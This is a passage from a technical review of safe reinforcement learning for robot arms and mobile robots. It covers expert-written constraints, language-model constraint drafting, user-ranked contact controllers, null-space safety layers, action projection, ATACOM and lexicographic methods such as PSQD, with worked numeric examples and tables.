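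They wrote one rule against each habit. The first, about 15 lines of Python, blocks a right turn after a left turn, or a left after a right, until the robot has driven forward. With all three rules in force during training, the unwanted behaviour almost disappeared and the success rate rose from about 87 to 95 per cent. The rules mainly concern efficiency, so the experiment is more informative about how to write down expert knowledge than about how to prevent injuries.

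The rules were also precise enough for a computer to check. Corsi and colleagues took 60 networks trained with the rules and 60 trained without them, and used a program that searches all possible inputs for a violation. All 60 networks trained without the rules could turn back and forth, as could 22 of those trained with them. The program proved that the other 38 never would. Some other checks ran out of time after 36 hours.

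The 22 failures arose because training applied the rules as a penalty for each violation. A controller that blocked the forbidden turn when the robot tried to make it would obey the rule whatever the network had learned. The expert would then have to check how the rules combine. For example, a robot that had turned left through 180 degrees could neither keep turning nor turn back, so it could only drive forward, whatever was in front of it.

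Corsi and colleagues present the method as a way for domain experts to state requirements directly, but they list having to learn scenario-based programming as a limitation. They tried at most three rules at once. They measured how the trained robots behaved and did not test how well domain experts could write the rules.

### Reusing the work

*System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) describes generating expert constraints as "challenging, understudied and domain-dependent". Its method rewards a learning agent for satisfying constraints written as logical formulas, such as "stay at least this far from the object, or drive slowly near it". Writing the formula is easy once someone knows which objects and distances matter, but these change from one setting to the next.

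Sun and colleagues make a similar complaint about safe controllers in general, which experts must redesign whenever the robot, task or surroundings change. A speed limit designed for a wheeled vehicle may not suit a humanoid carrying a package, and when the humanoid starts loading a truck, its arms need constraints too.

The toolkit puts the parts that change in separate modules. One describes the robot, another connects to the real or simulated machine, a third contains the goals and obstacles, a fourth proposes commands, and a fifth corrects them for safety. To move from simulation to the real humanoid, the researchers replaced the module that connects to the machine and added the headset as a sensor, but kept the same safety algorithms.

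Choosing and tuning those algorithms still took work. Sun and colleagues tried about 120 parameter values for each of five methods, in simulations of different tasks. No method was best in every test, as two of the hardest show. Both had 50 moving obstacles, and a run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 200 steps without a collision.

| Safety method | Robot fixed in place | Robot free to move around |
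|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 48% | 85% |
| Sliding mode algorithm | 95% | 47% |

The sliding mode algorithm corrects a command only when the robot crosses a safety threshold, and considers only the worst breach. An expert who picked it after testing a stationary robot would have chosen badly for a moving one. A toolkit makes it quick to test algorithms on both, but someone still has to know that both tests are necessary.

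Task templates also save work, because an expert describes a kind of task once for many similar objects. The doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Padalkar, 2026) uses templates that engineers first designed for people who control a wheelchair-mounted arm with a joystick or muscle signals. A template divides a task into phases. For each phase, an expert specifies how a few inputs produce the gripper's full motion, which limits apply, and what distance or angle triggers the next phase.

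The template for pouring has three phases. The robot carries the flask towards the mug without tilting it, then tilts it by an amount that depends on the remaining distance, and finally pours without moving sideways. It must stay above the table throughout. Padalkar reused this template unchanged from the earlier work, but had a learned policy provide the inputs instead of a person. The real robot learned to pour two table-tennis balls into a mug in about 16 minutes of training, with no collisions.

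Padalkar calls designing templates "cumbersome", especially for new tasks, and notes that it often takes several iterations. Training a policy without the template also took effort, because Padalkar had to write a detailed reward by hand, with separate phases, a 4 cm threshold between them and different weights for moving and tilting. The reward included much of the same knowledge as the template, but it only discouraged collisions.

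Demonstrations can replace part of a template. To teach a robot to plug in and lock a cable connector, a person guided its arm through the movement by hand several times. The robot then explored widely where the demonstrations differed and stayed close to them where they agreed. The expert added four inequalities that kept the connector within 2 mm of its aligned position in two directions. The robot failed when it only copied the demonstrations, but with learning added it mastered the task in about 45 attempts. The expert had to write much less than a template requires, although only the four inequalities were firm limits.

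None of these three projects measured the human effort its method was meant to save. Padalkar reports training time to the minute, but neither Padalkar nor Corsi and colleagues report design hours. The main text of *SPARK* doesn't compare experts working with and without the toolkit. Error rates are missing too, so this work doesn't show how often a competent engineer gets a margin or a sign wrong.

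### Language models as drafters

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses a language model to turn ordinary instructions into constraints for mobile robots. The model fills in a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" fills the first three. For "Be quiet around the bed", the model has to choose a distance, a speed limit or both. The researchers told the model to ask for clarification if an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another.

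A separate system finds the bed with a camera and marks its position on a map. A safety filter then simulates possible movements a short time ahead and changes any command that would break the rule. Because the filter tries only a sample of movements over a limited time, Feng and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of lasting safety.

An instruction about the bed often means "stay away or go slowly". A ranked controller cannot use this "or" directly, because all its top-level inequalities must hold at once. The expert can instead apply the speed limit only near the bed. The limit can fall gradually as the robot gets closer, as it does under a barrier condition, to avoid a sudden change at the boundary.

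The form has an advantage over letting a language model steer the robot, because a nurse can read "bed, 1 m, 0.3 m/s" and correct it before the robot moves. Someone should check these values, since the filter will enforce a wrong distance as strictly as a right one. The expert still writes the form, the filter and the model of the robot in advance, but the numbers are filled in during use.

Other projects give language models more to do. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) reports that a model wrote consistently valid barrier functions from scratch for a simulated car, over three rounds of human instructions. This is encouraging but limited evidence for the arm, because keeping a car in its lane involves far fewer shapes and distances than protecting a person from every part of an arm. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*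 (2026) summarises a system that updates the areas a mobile robot must avoid, using a model that handles both images and text. A filter then recalculates which commands are safe.

In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), a robot keeps its safety constraints in a library, separate from its planner. A small model selects the constraints that apply to the current instruction and camera image, and the planner receives only those. The robot can reuse the library across tasks and add constraints as it discovers new hazards. This reduces repeated work but introduces a new kind of error, since even a correct constraint has no effect if the model fails to select it. The constraints also guide a plan made of whole actions, so a lower-level controller would still have to enforce joint limits.

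### Letting the user set the order

Experts can write the formulas but may not be the right people to rank them. A robot that washes someone in bed may touch the person's shoulder, stomach and arm at once, and easing the pressure on one can increase it on another. Which part matters most depends on the person. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the controllers in advance and uses the user's feedback to determine their order.

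One controller moves the gripper along a planned path. For each body part that the arm touches, another controller pushes back in proportion to the force above a comfort threshold. If the threshold for a shoulder is 10 N and the arm presses with 12 N, that controller responds to the extra 2 N. The robot combines these controllers by null-space projection.

To choose starting thresholds, Madan and colleagues asked 98 adults, half of whom reported a disability, which of 37 body regions they would accept a robot touching. The threshold for each region is 70 per cent of a published pain limit, multiplied by how often people chose that region relative to the most popular one. A region that people chose half as often as the most popular one therefore starts at 35 per cent of its pain limit.

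Seven body parts can be ranked in 5,040 possible orders, too many to try on a person. The learning algorithm fills the ranking from the top, one place at a time. For each place, it estimates how well each option would work, given the current forces and the places already filled, and adds a bonus for uncertainty so that it also tries less familiar options. The sequence matters because each controller leaves less freedom for those ranked below it.

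When the user says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the threshold for the abdomen and withdraws to a safe position. It then copies the situation into a digital twin, a simulated version of the robot and the person, where it tries different rankings until the ranking stops changing, and then it resumes contact. These pauses averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the robot learned the user's preferences. When Madan and colleagues made the collision shapes in the twin less accurate, the robot needed about 12 per cent more feedback.

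The study also measured how much effort it takes users to give feedback. Such data on the work of specification are rare. Eleven people tried both describing their discomfort in words and requesting a change of force in newtons. Ten preferred words, and the group rated using words as significantly less demanding, hurried and irritating.

In simulated bed baths, the learned order exceeded comfort thresholds significantly less often than either a fixed order based on the survey or a simple rule that moved the most violated constraint to the top. The fixed order sometimes finished sooner but was less comfortable. Eight people without visible mobility limitations then tried the learned order and the simple rule on a real arm, and seven preferred the learned order. On a five-point scale, they rated the learned order 3.06 for task performance and the simple rule 2.53. The ratings for safety (4.65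 and 4.59) and comfort (4.82 and 4.65) differed too little to mean much with eight participants. The people the robot is meant for, who may be unable to move away from it, have not yet tested it.

The method allows any order, including one that puts the path above someone's comfort. That is reasonable for preferences, which people may want to trade against finishing the bath, but a limit that prevents injury should not depend on a learned order. An expert could put a maximum force for each body part in a fixed top level and let the user rank everything below it.

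## Can a robot learn its task underneath fixed safety layers?

Robots have learned tasks underneath fixed safety layers, both in simulation and on real arms. A fixed avoidance layer prevents collisions during training, but it doesn't make the task easier to learn. In the earliest of these experiments, learning succeeded only after experts added constraints that roughly guided the robot's search. The learning algorithm also gets less information, because the layer turns many different commands into the same motion.

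### Reaching and grasping under fixed constraints

Lundell and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move its gripper to a target in a space with an obstacle. The policy stored velocities at points spread through the space, and the gripper moved at a weighted average of the velocities stored nearby. In each attempt, the algorithm added random noise to the stored velocities, ran the motion and computed a reward, which was higher the closer the gripper finished to the target. It then shifted the stored velocities towards the noise that had produced the highest rewards in the five best attempts.

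They tested three sets of fixed layers, with ten runs for each and up to 300 attempts per run.

| Fixed layers above the learned reach | Values to learn | Runs with a collision | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 747 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 747 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance, plus a plane the gripper must stay on | 98 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 84.4 attempts on average |

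Ten runs without a collision would be weak evidence on their own, because a controller that collides in one run out of four would still complete ten clean runs about 6 per cent of the time. The better reason to trust the result is that the controller cannot issue a command that its model of the obstacle predicts would cause a collision, and in a simulation that model can be exact.

Avoidance alone did not bring the robot closer to mastering the task. Lundell and colleagues attribute this to their map-like policy, which works poorly in three dimensions. Confining the robot to a plane cut the number of points from 249 to 49 and the velocities stored at each from three to two. But choosing a useful plane requires an expert to know that the target lies on it, which is knowledge about the task rather than about safety. The initial noise setting also differed, at 4 in the three-dimensional runs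 and 0.001 in the two-dimensional ones, so some of the difference in results may come from tuning.

The researchers then used a real arm, an ABB YuMi, and fixed most of the grasp in advance. Fixed controllers brought the gripper to the surface of an imaginary cylinder around the object, kept it aligned with the cylinder's axis, and then moved it inwards to close on the object. The robot had to learn where around the object to grasp. Only grasps near the short edges worked, because the gripper couldn't open wide enough for the long sides. The researchers used two objects, a box and an oddly shaped toy. A further constraint fixed the grasp height for the box. The toy could be gripped only at certain heights, so the robot had to learn the height as well.

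All ten runs with each object succeeded. The robot needed an average of 16.3 attempts for the box and 39 for the toy, including eight before the first update. The box took 58 per cent fewer attempts than the toy, although the paper reports 49 per cent. Lundell and colleagues attribute the difference to the box's extra constraint, which left one dimension to search instead of two. But the box was also easier to grasp, and its reward used different weights, so the constraint probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

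Sixteen attempts is very few for a real robot, but it had to learn only 11 values for the box policy. That policy was also specific to one object in one position. Lundell and colleagues expect such a policy to transfer poorly if someone rotates the object, and suggest larger neural networks as a remedy.

### Why penalise a command the robot cannot carry out?

Yang, Stork and Stoyanov (2021) built a more general framework on the same principle in *Null Space Based Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Safety Constraints*. Joint limits and obstacle avoidance rank higher, and a reinforcement learning algorithm explores only in their null space. The constraints change between phases of the task, which guides exploration much as the plane did for the reaching arm. In simulations of several redundant robots, the method learned safely and efficiently.

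In this framework and in the 2018 experiments, only the lowest level learned. Ranking several learned policies is a different problem, and Rietz and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning had no equivalent of null-space control for doing so.

Yang, Stork and Stoyanov also penalised the policy for commands that would violate higher-ranked constraints, although the layers above prevent the robot from carrying them out. They added the penalty to speed up learning, and it helps because of how the correction affects the learning signal.

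In the earlier example of the two-joint arm at the wall, J = (0.4, 0.2) and the approach limit is 0.1 m/s. The controller replaces any command that would exceed the limit with the closest one that meets it.

| Policy's command (rad/s) | Approach speed it asks for | Command the robot carries out | Squared size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.44, 0.12) | 0.20 m/s | (0.24, 0.02) | 0.05 |
| (0.60, 0.20) | 0.28 m/s | (0.24, 0.02) | 0.162 |
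| (0.84, 0.32) | 0.40 m/s | (0.24, 0.02) | 0.45 |

The robot makes the same motion and earns the same reward in all three cases. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026). It gets worse when two limits bind a two-joint arm at once, because every command in a whole region then produces the same motion.

Suppose the best action here is to approach more slowly, at 0.06 m/s, with the command (0.16, −0.02). A policy that outputs (0.60, 0.20) would have to move its command back towards the safe range by 0.4 rad/s before the robot's behaviour changed. Smaller steps in that direction have no effect, so the algorithm can't learn from trying them that the direction is better.

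The policy may also command speeds that the reward never favoured. If a policy commands 0.4 m/s and an expert later raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.3 m/s, the robot will immediately move at 0.3 m/s. Raising a limit therefore requires new tests.

### Should the filter belong to the policy or to the world?

Many learning algorithms for robots train two networks, a critic and a policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a command, and training shifts the policy's commands in the direction that raises this estimate. The safety filter can go in either of two places in this scheme, and aliasing causes problems in both.

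It is simpler to treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. The learning algorithm stays unchanged, and the critic has to learn from experience what happens to unsafe commands. *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026) separates safety from the learning signal in this way and credits the separation with more effective exploration.

A perfect critic gives all three commands in the table the same value. Its estimate is therefore flat in the direction of the wall, so the policy gets no signal to back off. Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic, then moved the policy 50 steps in the direction that increased the critic's estimate. The policy's commands never became safe, and correcting them did not produce the best safe command. Real critics are imperfect, which can help,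 probably because a network smooths the sharp edge where the flat region begins.

The alternative is to treat the filter as the policy's last layer. The algorithm then calculates how the corrected command depends on the original one and includes this in each update. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the formula. For a flat limit like the wall's, the algorithm multiplies the update by

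M = I − J⁺J,

which is the null-space projector from the second section. Here M has the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). An update along the wall, such as (1, −2), passes through unchanged. An update straight back from the wall, (−0.4, −0.2), becomes (0, 0). When no limit binds, M is the identity matrix and has no effect.

Leaving M out doesn't solve the problem, because it generally biases the update. If the task rewards getting closer to the wall, training keeps increasing the commanded speed even though the robot's motion stays the same. Because one network produces all the commands, these useless changes can also alter what the robot does in other situations. Including M removes the bias, but at the limit it also removes the part of the update that could bring the policy's commands back within range.

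Policies that choose commands at random, as many do to explore, need a different correction. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm should use the probability of the command the policy proposed and the reward for the command the robot carried out. If the policy proposes (0.60, 0.20), the robot executes (0.24, 0.02) and the result is good, the policy should become more likely to propose (0.60, 0.20) again. Using the probability of the corrected command fails because the safety layer moves many proposals exactly onto the limit, where the usual formula for a probability density doesn't apply.

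Q-learning has no separate policy. It estimates the long-term cost of each command and picks the cheapest, and correcting that choice afterwards can give a poor result. Suppose the cheapest command is (0.60, 0.20), and an error in the first joint's speed costs four times as much as the same error in the second:

cost = 4(q̇₁ − 0.6)² + (q̇₂ − 0.2)².

The closest command that satisfies the wall constraint is (0.24, 0.02), with a cost of 0.551. The lowest-cost command that satisfies it is (0.375, −0.25), with a cost of 0.405. The correction's cost is 36 per cent higher because it treats both joints alike. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the lowest-cost command among the safe ones from the start, and doing the same when the algorithm updates its estimates.

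Their paper includes only one small simulation, in which a point had to stay inside a circle despite random disturbances. Markgraf and colleagues provide a broader test and prove that the best achievable performance is the same wherever the filter is placed. For stochastic policies whose critic rates situations rather than individual commands, the updates are also identical at every step.

For policies without randomness, it matters in practice whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point navigating around obstacles, and an energy system that must keep a building warm cheaply. With no further remedy, results were similar on the pendulum but clearly better on the other three tasks when the filter was outside the policy. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

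### Penalties that only affect learning

The usual remedy, which Yang, Stork and Stoyanov chose, is to penalize commands that need correcting. Markgraf and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the three commands in the table receive penalties of 0.05, 0.162 and 0.45. They are no longer rewarded equally, so training pushes the policy back towards the limit.

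The filter enforces the limit whatever the penalty weight, so safety doesn't depend on someone guessing the right weight, which was the first section's objection to penalties. A badly chosen weight still reduces performance. On the pendulum, large weights made results much worse when the filter was outside the policy. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced the performance of random policies.

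With the filter inside the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the part of the update that M removes, so the penalty has to reach the policy another way. One option is to add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This moves an unsafe command back to the limit but no further, since a safe command has no penalty. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to predict all future corrections, which can move the policy well inside the safe range. The critic worked better for the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system, while the direct penalty worked better for navigation.

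With the better of these two remedies, a filter inside the policy always did at least as well as one outside it with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For most robots, it therefore seems sensible to start with a filter outside the policy and a modest penalty. None of the four tests involved a robot arm or ranked safety constraints against one another, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to a full hierarchy.

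In an experiment on contact forces, the safety mechanism alone also taught the policy too little. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020), policies trained with a penalty for safety violations reached a reward of 100 within 12,000 steps, while those trained without it needed as many as 20,000. Some of the unpenalised policies kept colliding and ending their attempts early. The set-up differs from ranking safety above reward, because the robot could reach the point of violation before a fail-safe intervened.

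### Giving the policy only safe commands

A designer can also avoid the need for correction. In the grasping experiments, Lundell and colleagues let the policy command only motion along the cylinder's surface, so it could not command motion off it. This is easy for an equality constraint because the number of free directions stays the same. It is harder for a wall because the gripper can move in every direction when it is far away but loses one of them on contact.

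*Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold*, or ATACOM, extends the idea to such limits. *Learning on the Manifold* (2021) introduced the method, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) developed its theory. As motivation, AIhub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (2021) explains that methods that leave a robot to learn its limits during training tend to be slower and cannot ensure safety throughout.

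ATACOM adds a variable μ to the robot's state that measures the room left before the limit. For the wall, μ is the distance h. Liu and colleagues call μ a slack variable, but it measures unused room, unlike the slack in a hierarchical quadratic program, which measures a breach. The distance and μ must always change together, and μ can change only slowly when it is small. The policy's output then selects among the combined changes that meet these conditions.

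For a gripper that moves straight towards or away from the wall, this comes down to a scaling factor. If the policy asks for a speed a, the gripper moves at

v = a × βh / √(1 + (βh)²),

where β sets how close to the wall the scaling begins. Far from the wall the factor is almost 1, and at the wall it is 0. If a is at most 1 m/s, the approach speed never exceeds βh, so the gripper satisfies the barrier condition from the second section and never quite reaches the wall.

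As long as h is above zero, different commands produce different motions, so there is no aliasing, but the learning signal weakens near the wall. With β = 10 per metre and the gripper 1 mm away, commands between 0 and 1 m/s produce speeds between 0 and 1 cm/s, so the differences in reward are also small.

The method needs only matrix operations, with no optimisation problem to solve in each cycle and no backup policy. It requires smooth constraint formulas and a model of the robot. The number of limits active at once can't exceed the number of independent controls, which is seven for a seven-joint arm, and the motors must be strong enough to carry out the resulting command.

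Liu and colleagues prove that the violation stays bounded if the model is slightly wrong. In the wall example, an unmodelled drift of 0.01 m/s and a correction gain of 1 per second allow a violation of up to 1 cm. Raising the gain to 10 per second reduces this to 1 mm, provided the controller runs fast enough. The controller estimates the velocity of people and other moving obstacles and compensates for it. It has to ignore an obstacle that is moving away, because otherwise the robot follows it.

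Liu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that played air hockey, striking a puck towards a goal without hitting the table. Earlier work with ATACOM had put only fully trained policies on real robots. Here the policy kept learning on the arm itself, while a second robot reset the game between attempts. Learning this fast task, with its frequent contact, is a much more demanding test of learning under fixed constraints than choosing where to grip a box.

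The original scaling slows the gripper in both directions, so a robot that has come close to a wall has trouble getting away from it. This hampers exploration, especially early in training. To fix this, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the scaling only to commands that would bring the robot closer to the wall. The table shows the difference for β = 10 per metre and a policy output of 1 m/s.

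| Distance from the wall | Approach, both versions | Retreat, original | Retreat, directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.71 m/s | 0.71 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 mm | 0.01 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 1 m/s |

The gripper needs about 0.48 seconds to get from 1 mm to 10 cm away under the original method and 0.10 seconds under the directional one. In simulated tasks that included air hockey and a quadrotor, the directional method made learning significantly faster and sometimes improved the final performance. With a perfect model, the safety guarantee stays the same, because the two methods differ only in how they treat commands that were already safe.

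A hierarchical quadratic program does not have this problem. It also ranks constraints against each other, whereas ATACOM puts them all on one level above the task. An expert using ATACOM who wants collision avoidance to outrank the limit on a cup's tilt would have to add that order separately.

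## Can the ranking cover long-term consequences?

A ranking can cover long-term consequences if some part of it predicts them, but most of the controllers described so far choose each motion for the present instant only. A robot controlled this way can get stuck in front of an obstacle, safe but unable to finish its task, or reach a state from which every available command leads to an accident. Learned estimates of future reward can get a stuck robot moving again. To avoid running out of safe commands, a robot has to keep to a set of states that it can always stay in. Both the reward estimates and this set usually rely on neural networks, so they are less certain than a written limit.

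### Safe but stuck

Rietz and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is on the far side of a U-shaped obstacle. One policy learned to avoid the obstacle without having a goal to reach, and another learned to reach the goal in an empty space. Null-space control combines the two, with avoidance ranked first. The robot drives straight toward its goal until it gets stuck inside the U, where the avoidance policy blocks it from going any further.

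Suppose the goal is straight ahead and the policy commands 0.5 m/s forwards. At the obstacle, the closest permitted command is to stand still, so the next cycle starts from the same position and gives the same result. If the goal is slightly to the right, the robot slides along the obstacle until it meets the side of the U, then stops. It would have to back away from the goal to get out, but a policy trained in an empty space never commands that.

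Within null-space control, Rietz and colleagues see no remedy except programming a better lower-priority controller by hand. A policy trained with its safety layers in place, like those in the previous section, has a better chance of finding the detour, because its reward depends on where the robot ends up and it can learn by trial and error. The problem is more serious when a designer wants to combine separately trained policies.

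### Ranking values instead of motions

Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies the ranking to long-term results. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as maximising one reward, then a second as far as the first allows, and so on. They prove that their algorithms converge to policies that respect the ranking. Lexicographic reinforcement learning goes back to work by Gábor and colleagues in 1998. In a later variant by Wray and colleagues, which Balogh summarises, the order of priority can change with the robot's situation.

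These methods compare values rather than motions. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, discounted by a factor γ per step. A critic estimates this value.

Exact ties between values are as rare as exact ties in safety, so *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is known as PSQD, allows a small loss ε. An action is permitted if

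(highest safety value in this state) − (safety value of the action) ≤ ε.

The permitted actions form the action indifference space. For example, three actions might have values of 10, 9.8 and 4 under the safety task, with ε set to 0.5.

| Action | Safety value | Loss compared with the best | Permitted? | Task value | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| B | 9.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 3 | 12.8 |
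| C | 4 | 6 | No | 20 | 24 |

Under the ranking, the robot can choose only A or B, and it chooses B because B has the higher task value. A robot that added the two values would choose C. Raising C's task value to 1,000 would make no difference under the ranking, because PSQD gives forbidden actions like C a combined value of minus infinity.

### How the lower task learns its way round

PSQD first trains each task separately and keeps the value functions and recorded data. Its learning method also rewards variety, so training finds many good actions for each task instead of just one, which makes the indifference space larger. The resulting policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). In the example, it would choose B about 88 per cent of the time, A about 12 per cent, and C never.

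A designer can combine the value functions without further training. The robot will then respect the ranking but can still get stuck, because the lower task's values were learned without the obstacle. Those values are calculated as if the robot could take actions that the safety task will forbid.

The next step is to retrain the lower task using only permitted actions. Each update sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and that state's value now counts only the actions permitted there. In the PSQD simulations, the robot lost 5 points for every step it spent outside the goal area. Suppose the route through the obstacle takes four steps, the detour takes ten, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Before retraining, the route through the obstacle seems to be worth −19.7 and the detour −47.8, so the robot drives into the U. After retraining,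 waiting at the obstacle forever is worth −500, so the detour, at −47.8, is clearly better.

Retraining may not need new trials, because the algorithm can reuse the recordings from the separate training after discarding every step in which the robot took a forbidden action. This works if the remaining steps cover enough of the situations the robot will meet.

With three or more tasks, the algorithm retrains them in order of priority. Suppose the top task rewards moving left and the second rewards moving right. If the algorithm trains them separately, they may have no acceptable action in common, which would leave no actions available for the third task. Retraining the second task within the first one's indifference space prevents this, because the second task's best remaining action is then also acceptable for the first.

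This learning method provably converges to the best policy under the ranking when a table can store every value. Robots have too many states for a table and need neural networks, which only approximate the values.

### What the simulations found

The main test used a point moving around a square that contained a ∩-shaped obstacle, with the goal area at the top. Before retraining, the combined policy never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck when it started in the middle. After retraining, it drove out of the obstacle and around it. Its results matched those of a reference path planner, even when it learned from recordings alone.

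The researchers compared PSQD with five alternatives. In training, every method first learned to avoid the obstacle almost perfectly and then to reach the goal. Only PSQD avoided all collisions during the second stage. Some of the others reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. One alternative used the same test for forbidden actions as PSQD but subtracted 100 points for each instead of ruling them out, and it also failed to keep avoiding the obstacle.

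In another test, PSQD controlled a simulated Franka Panda arm with nine commands at each step. The arm had to reach a point without any joint entering a forbidden block of space. It stayed out of the block even before retraining, and retraining considerably improved its reaching. A policy that added the two value functions moved the arm through the block. These results are encouraging, but the block and the target never moved, and the researchers did not test PSQD on a real arm.

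The choice of ε had a large effect. The researchers tried eight values in the test with the ∩-shaped obstacle.

| ε | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Best possible | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near the best possible | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | The robot drives through it | Best possible |

### What a learned top level gives up

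Unlike a speed limit, an ε of 0.63 has no physical meaning, because its scale depends on the rewards. If a designer doubles the penalties in the safety task, the values roughly double and ε has to double too. The PSQD paper lists the need to choose ε by hand as a limitation, and suggests examining the values in important states and picking an ε that excludes the unwanted actions.

The ranking holds only for the values that the network has learned, so errors in the value function also affect which actions the robot may take. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.3, the difference between two estimates can be wrong by 0.6. With ε at 0.5, the robot might accept an action whose true loss is 1.1, or reject action B from the example.

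Small losses can also add up. A robot that gives up ε at every step can lose as much as ε/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is 50 points, five times the extra penalty for a collision in the test with the ∩-shaped obstacle. A written speed limit doesn't have this weakness, because complying with it in one cycle doesn't reduce the margin for the next.

The top level also has to learn what is dangerous. PSQD trains its highest-ranked task without restrictions, so the robot has to hit the obstacle to learn that collisions are bad. Balogh notes that the convergence proofs by Skalse and colleagues do not guarantee safety during learning either.

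Learning from recordings avoids new accidents, but the result then depends on what the recordings contain. For their ranked method, Yang and colleagues prove that the policy from the safety stage exceeds its cost budget by at most an amount that grows in proportion to

√(C/n) / (1 − γ)².

n is the number of recorded steps, and C limits how much more often a situation can occur under the new policy than in the recordings. Quadrupling the data halves the possible excess, while raising C from 1 to 9 triples it. If the policy reaches situations that are missing from the recordings, no finite C exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. Yang and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the term 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 40,000. They acknowledge that C is hard to estimate and that real performance may be much better than the bound.

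A learned top level can account for long-term consequences and handle requirements that nobody knows how to write as a formula. PSQD needs only a value function, not a Jacobian. It could also include predefined constraints, since a written inequality divides actions into permitted and forbidden ones just as its threshold ε does. An expert could put the written limits first, a learned estimate of long-term safety second and the task third. Errors in the learned estimate could then make the robot perform the task poorly or miss long-term dangers, but could not override the written limits. The PSQD experiments did not test this arrangement.

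### States with no safe command

A robot can be within all its position limits and still have no safe command left. Suppose a gripper is moving straight towards a wall at 1 m/s and can decelerate at no more than 2 m/s². It needs 25 cm to stop. If it is 20 cm from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision.

The remedy is to keep the robot inside a control-invariant set. In every state in such a set, at least one permitted command keeps the robot in the set, so a robot that starts inside never has to leave. For the gripper, one such set contains all states in which its speed v towards the wall satisfies

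v ≤ 2√h,

where h is the distance in metres. Full braking lowers v² by 4 for every metre travelled, and 4h falls at the same rate, so a gripper that satisfies the condition can go on satisfying it until it stops. A valid control barrier function also defines a control-invariant set.

The formula is this simple because the gripper moves along a line. The state of a six-joint arm consists of 12 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint. Checking 100 values of each would require examining 10²⁴ states. The states in which the arm can remain at rest form a control-invariant set that is easy to find. But if the controller must always be able to stop the arm within a very short time, the arm moves slowly.

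*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) approximates a larger set with a neural network. For each training example, the researchers choose a random arm posture and direction of motion, then calculate the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 steps without breaking a limit. The network learns to predict this speed. Generating 600,000 examples for four moving joints took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine, and generating 1.2 million for five joints took about 72 hours.

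A designer can lower the predicted speeds by a safety margin, but a smaller set is not necessarily control-invariant. Suppose the network mistakenly leaves out every state in which the gripper is between 10 and 12 cm from the wall. A gripper 13 cm away and moving toward the wall at 0.7 m/s can still stop in time, but it has to pass through the excluded range, which takes it out of the set for about 0.03 seconds.

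Lunardi and colleagues therefore define broader kinds of safe set, which let a robot leave as long as it can return within a certain number of steps. In the broadest kind, the robot can start outside the set if it is able to reach it and to postpone its arrival when the planned time gets close. They sampled 100,000 states near the edge of each learned set and counted how often their solver failed to find a way to meet each condition.

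| Condition | Four-joint set | Five-joint set |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the set | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Be inside again within 45 steps | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Broadest condition | 0.02% | 0.071% |

Neither learned set is control-invariant, and a robot that works close to its limits may spend much of its time near the edge of the set. The broader conditions also fail, though less often, so the proofs that depend on them don't strictly apply to these sets.

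### Planning a way to stop

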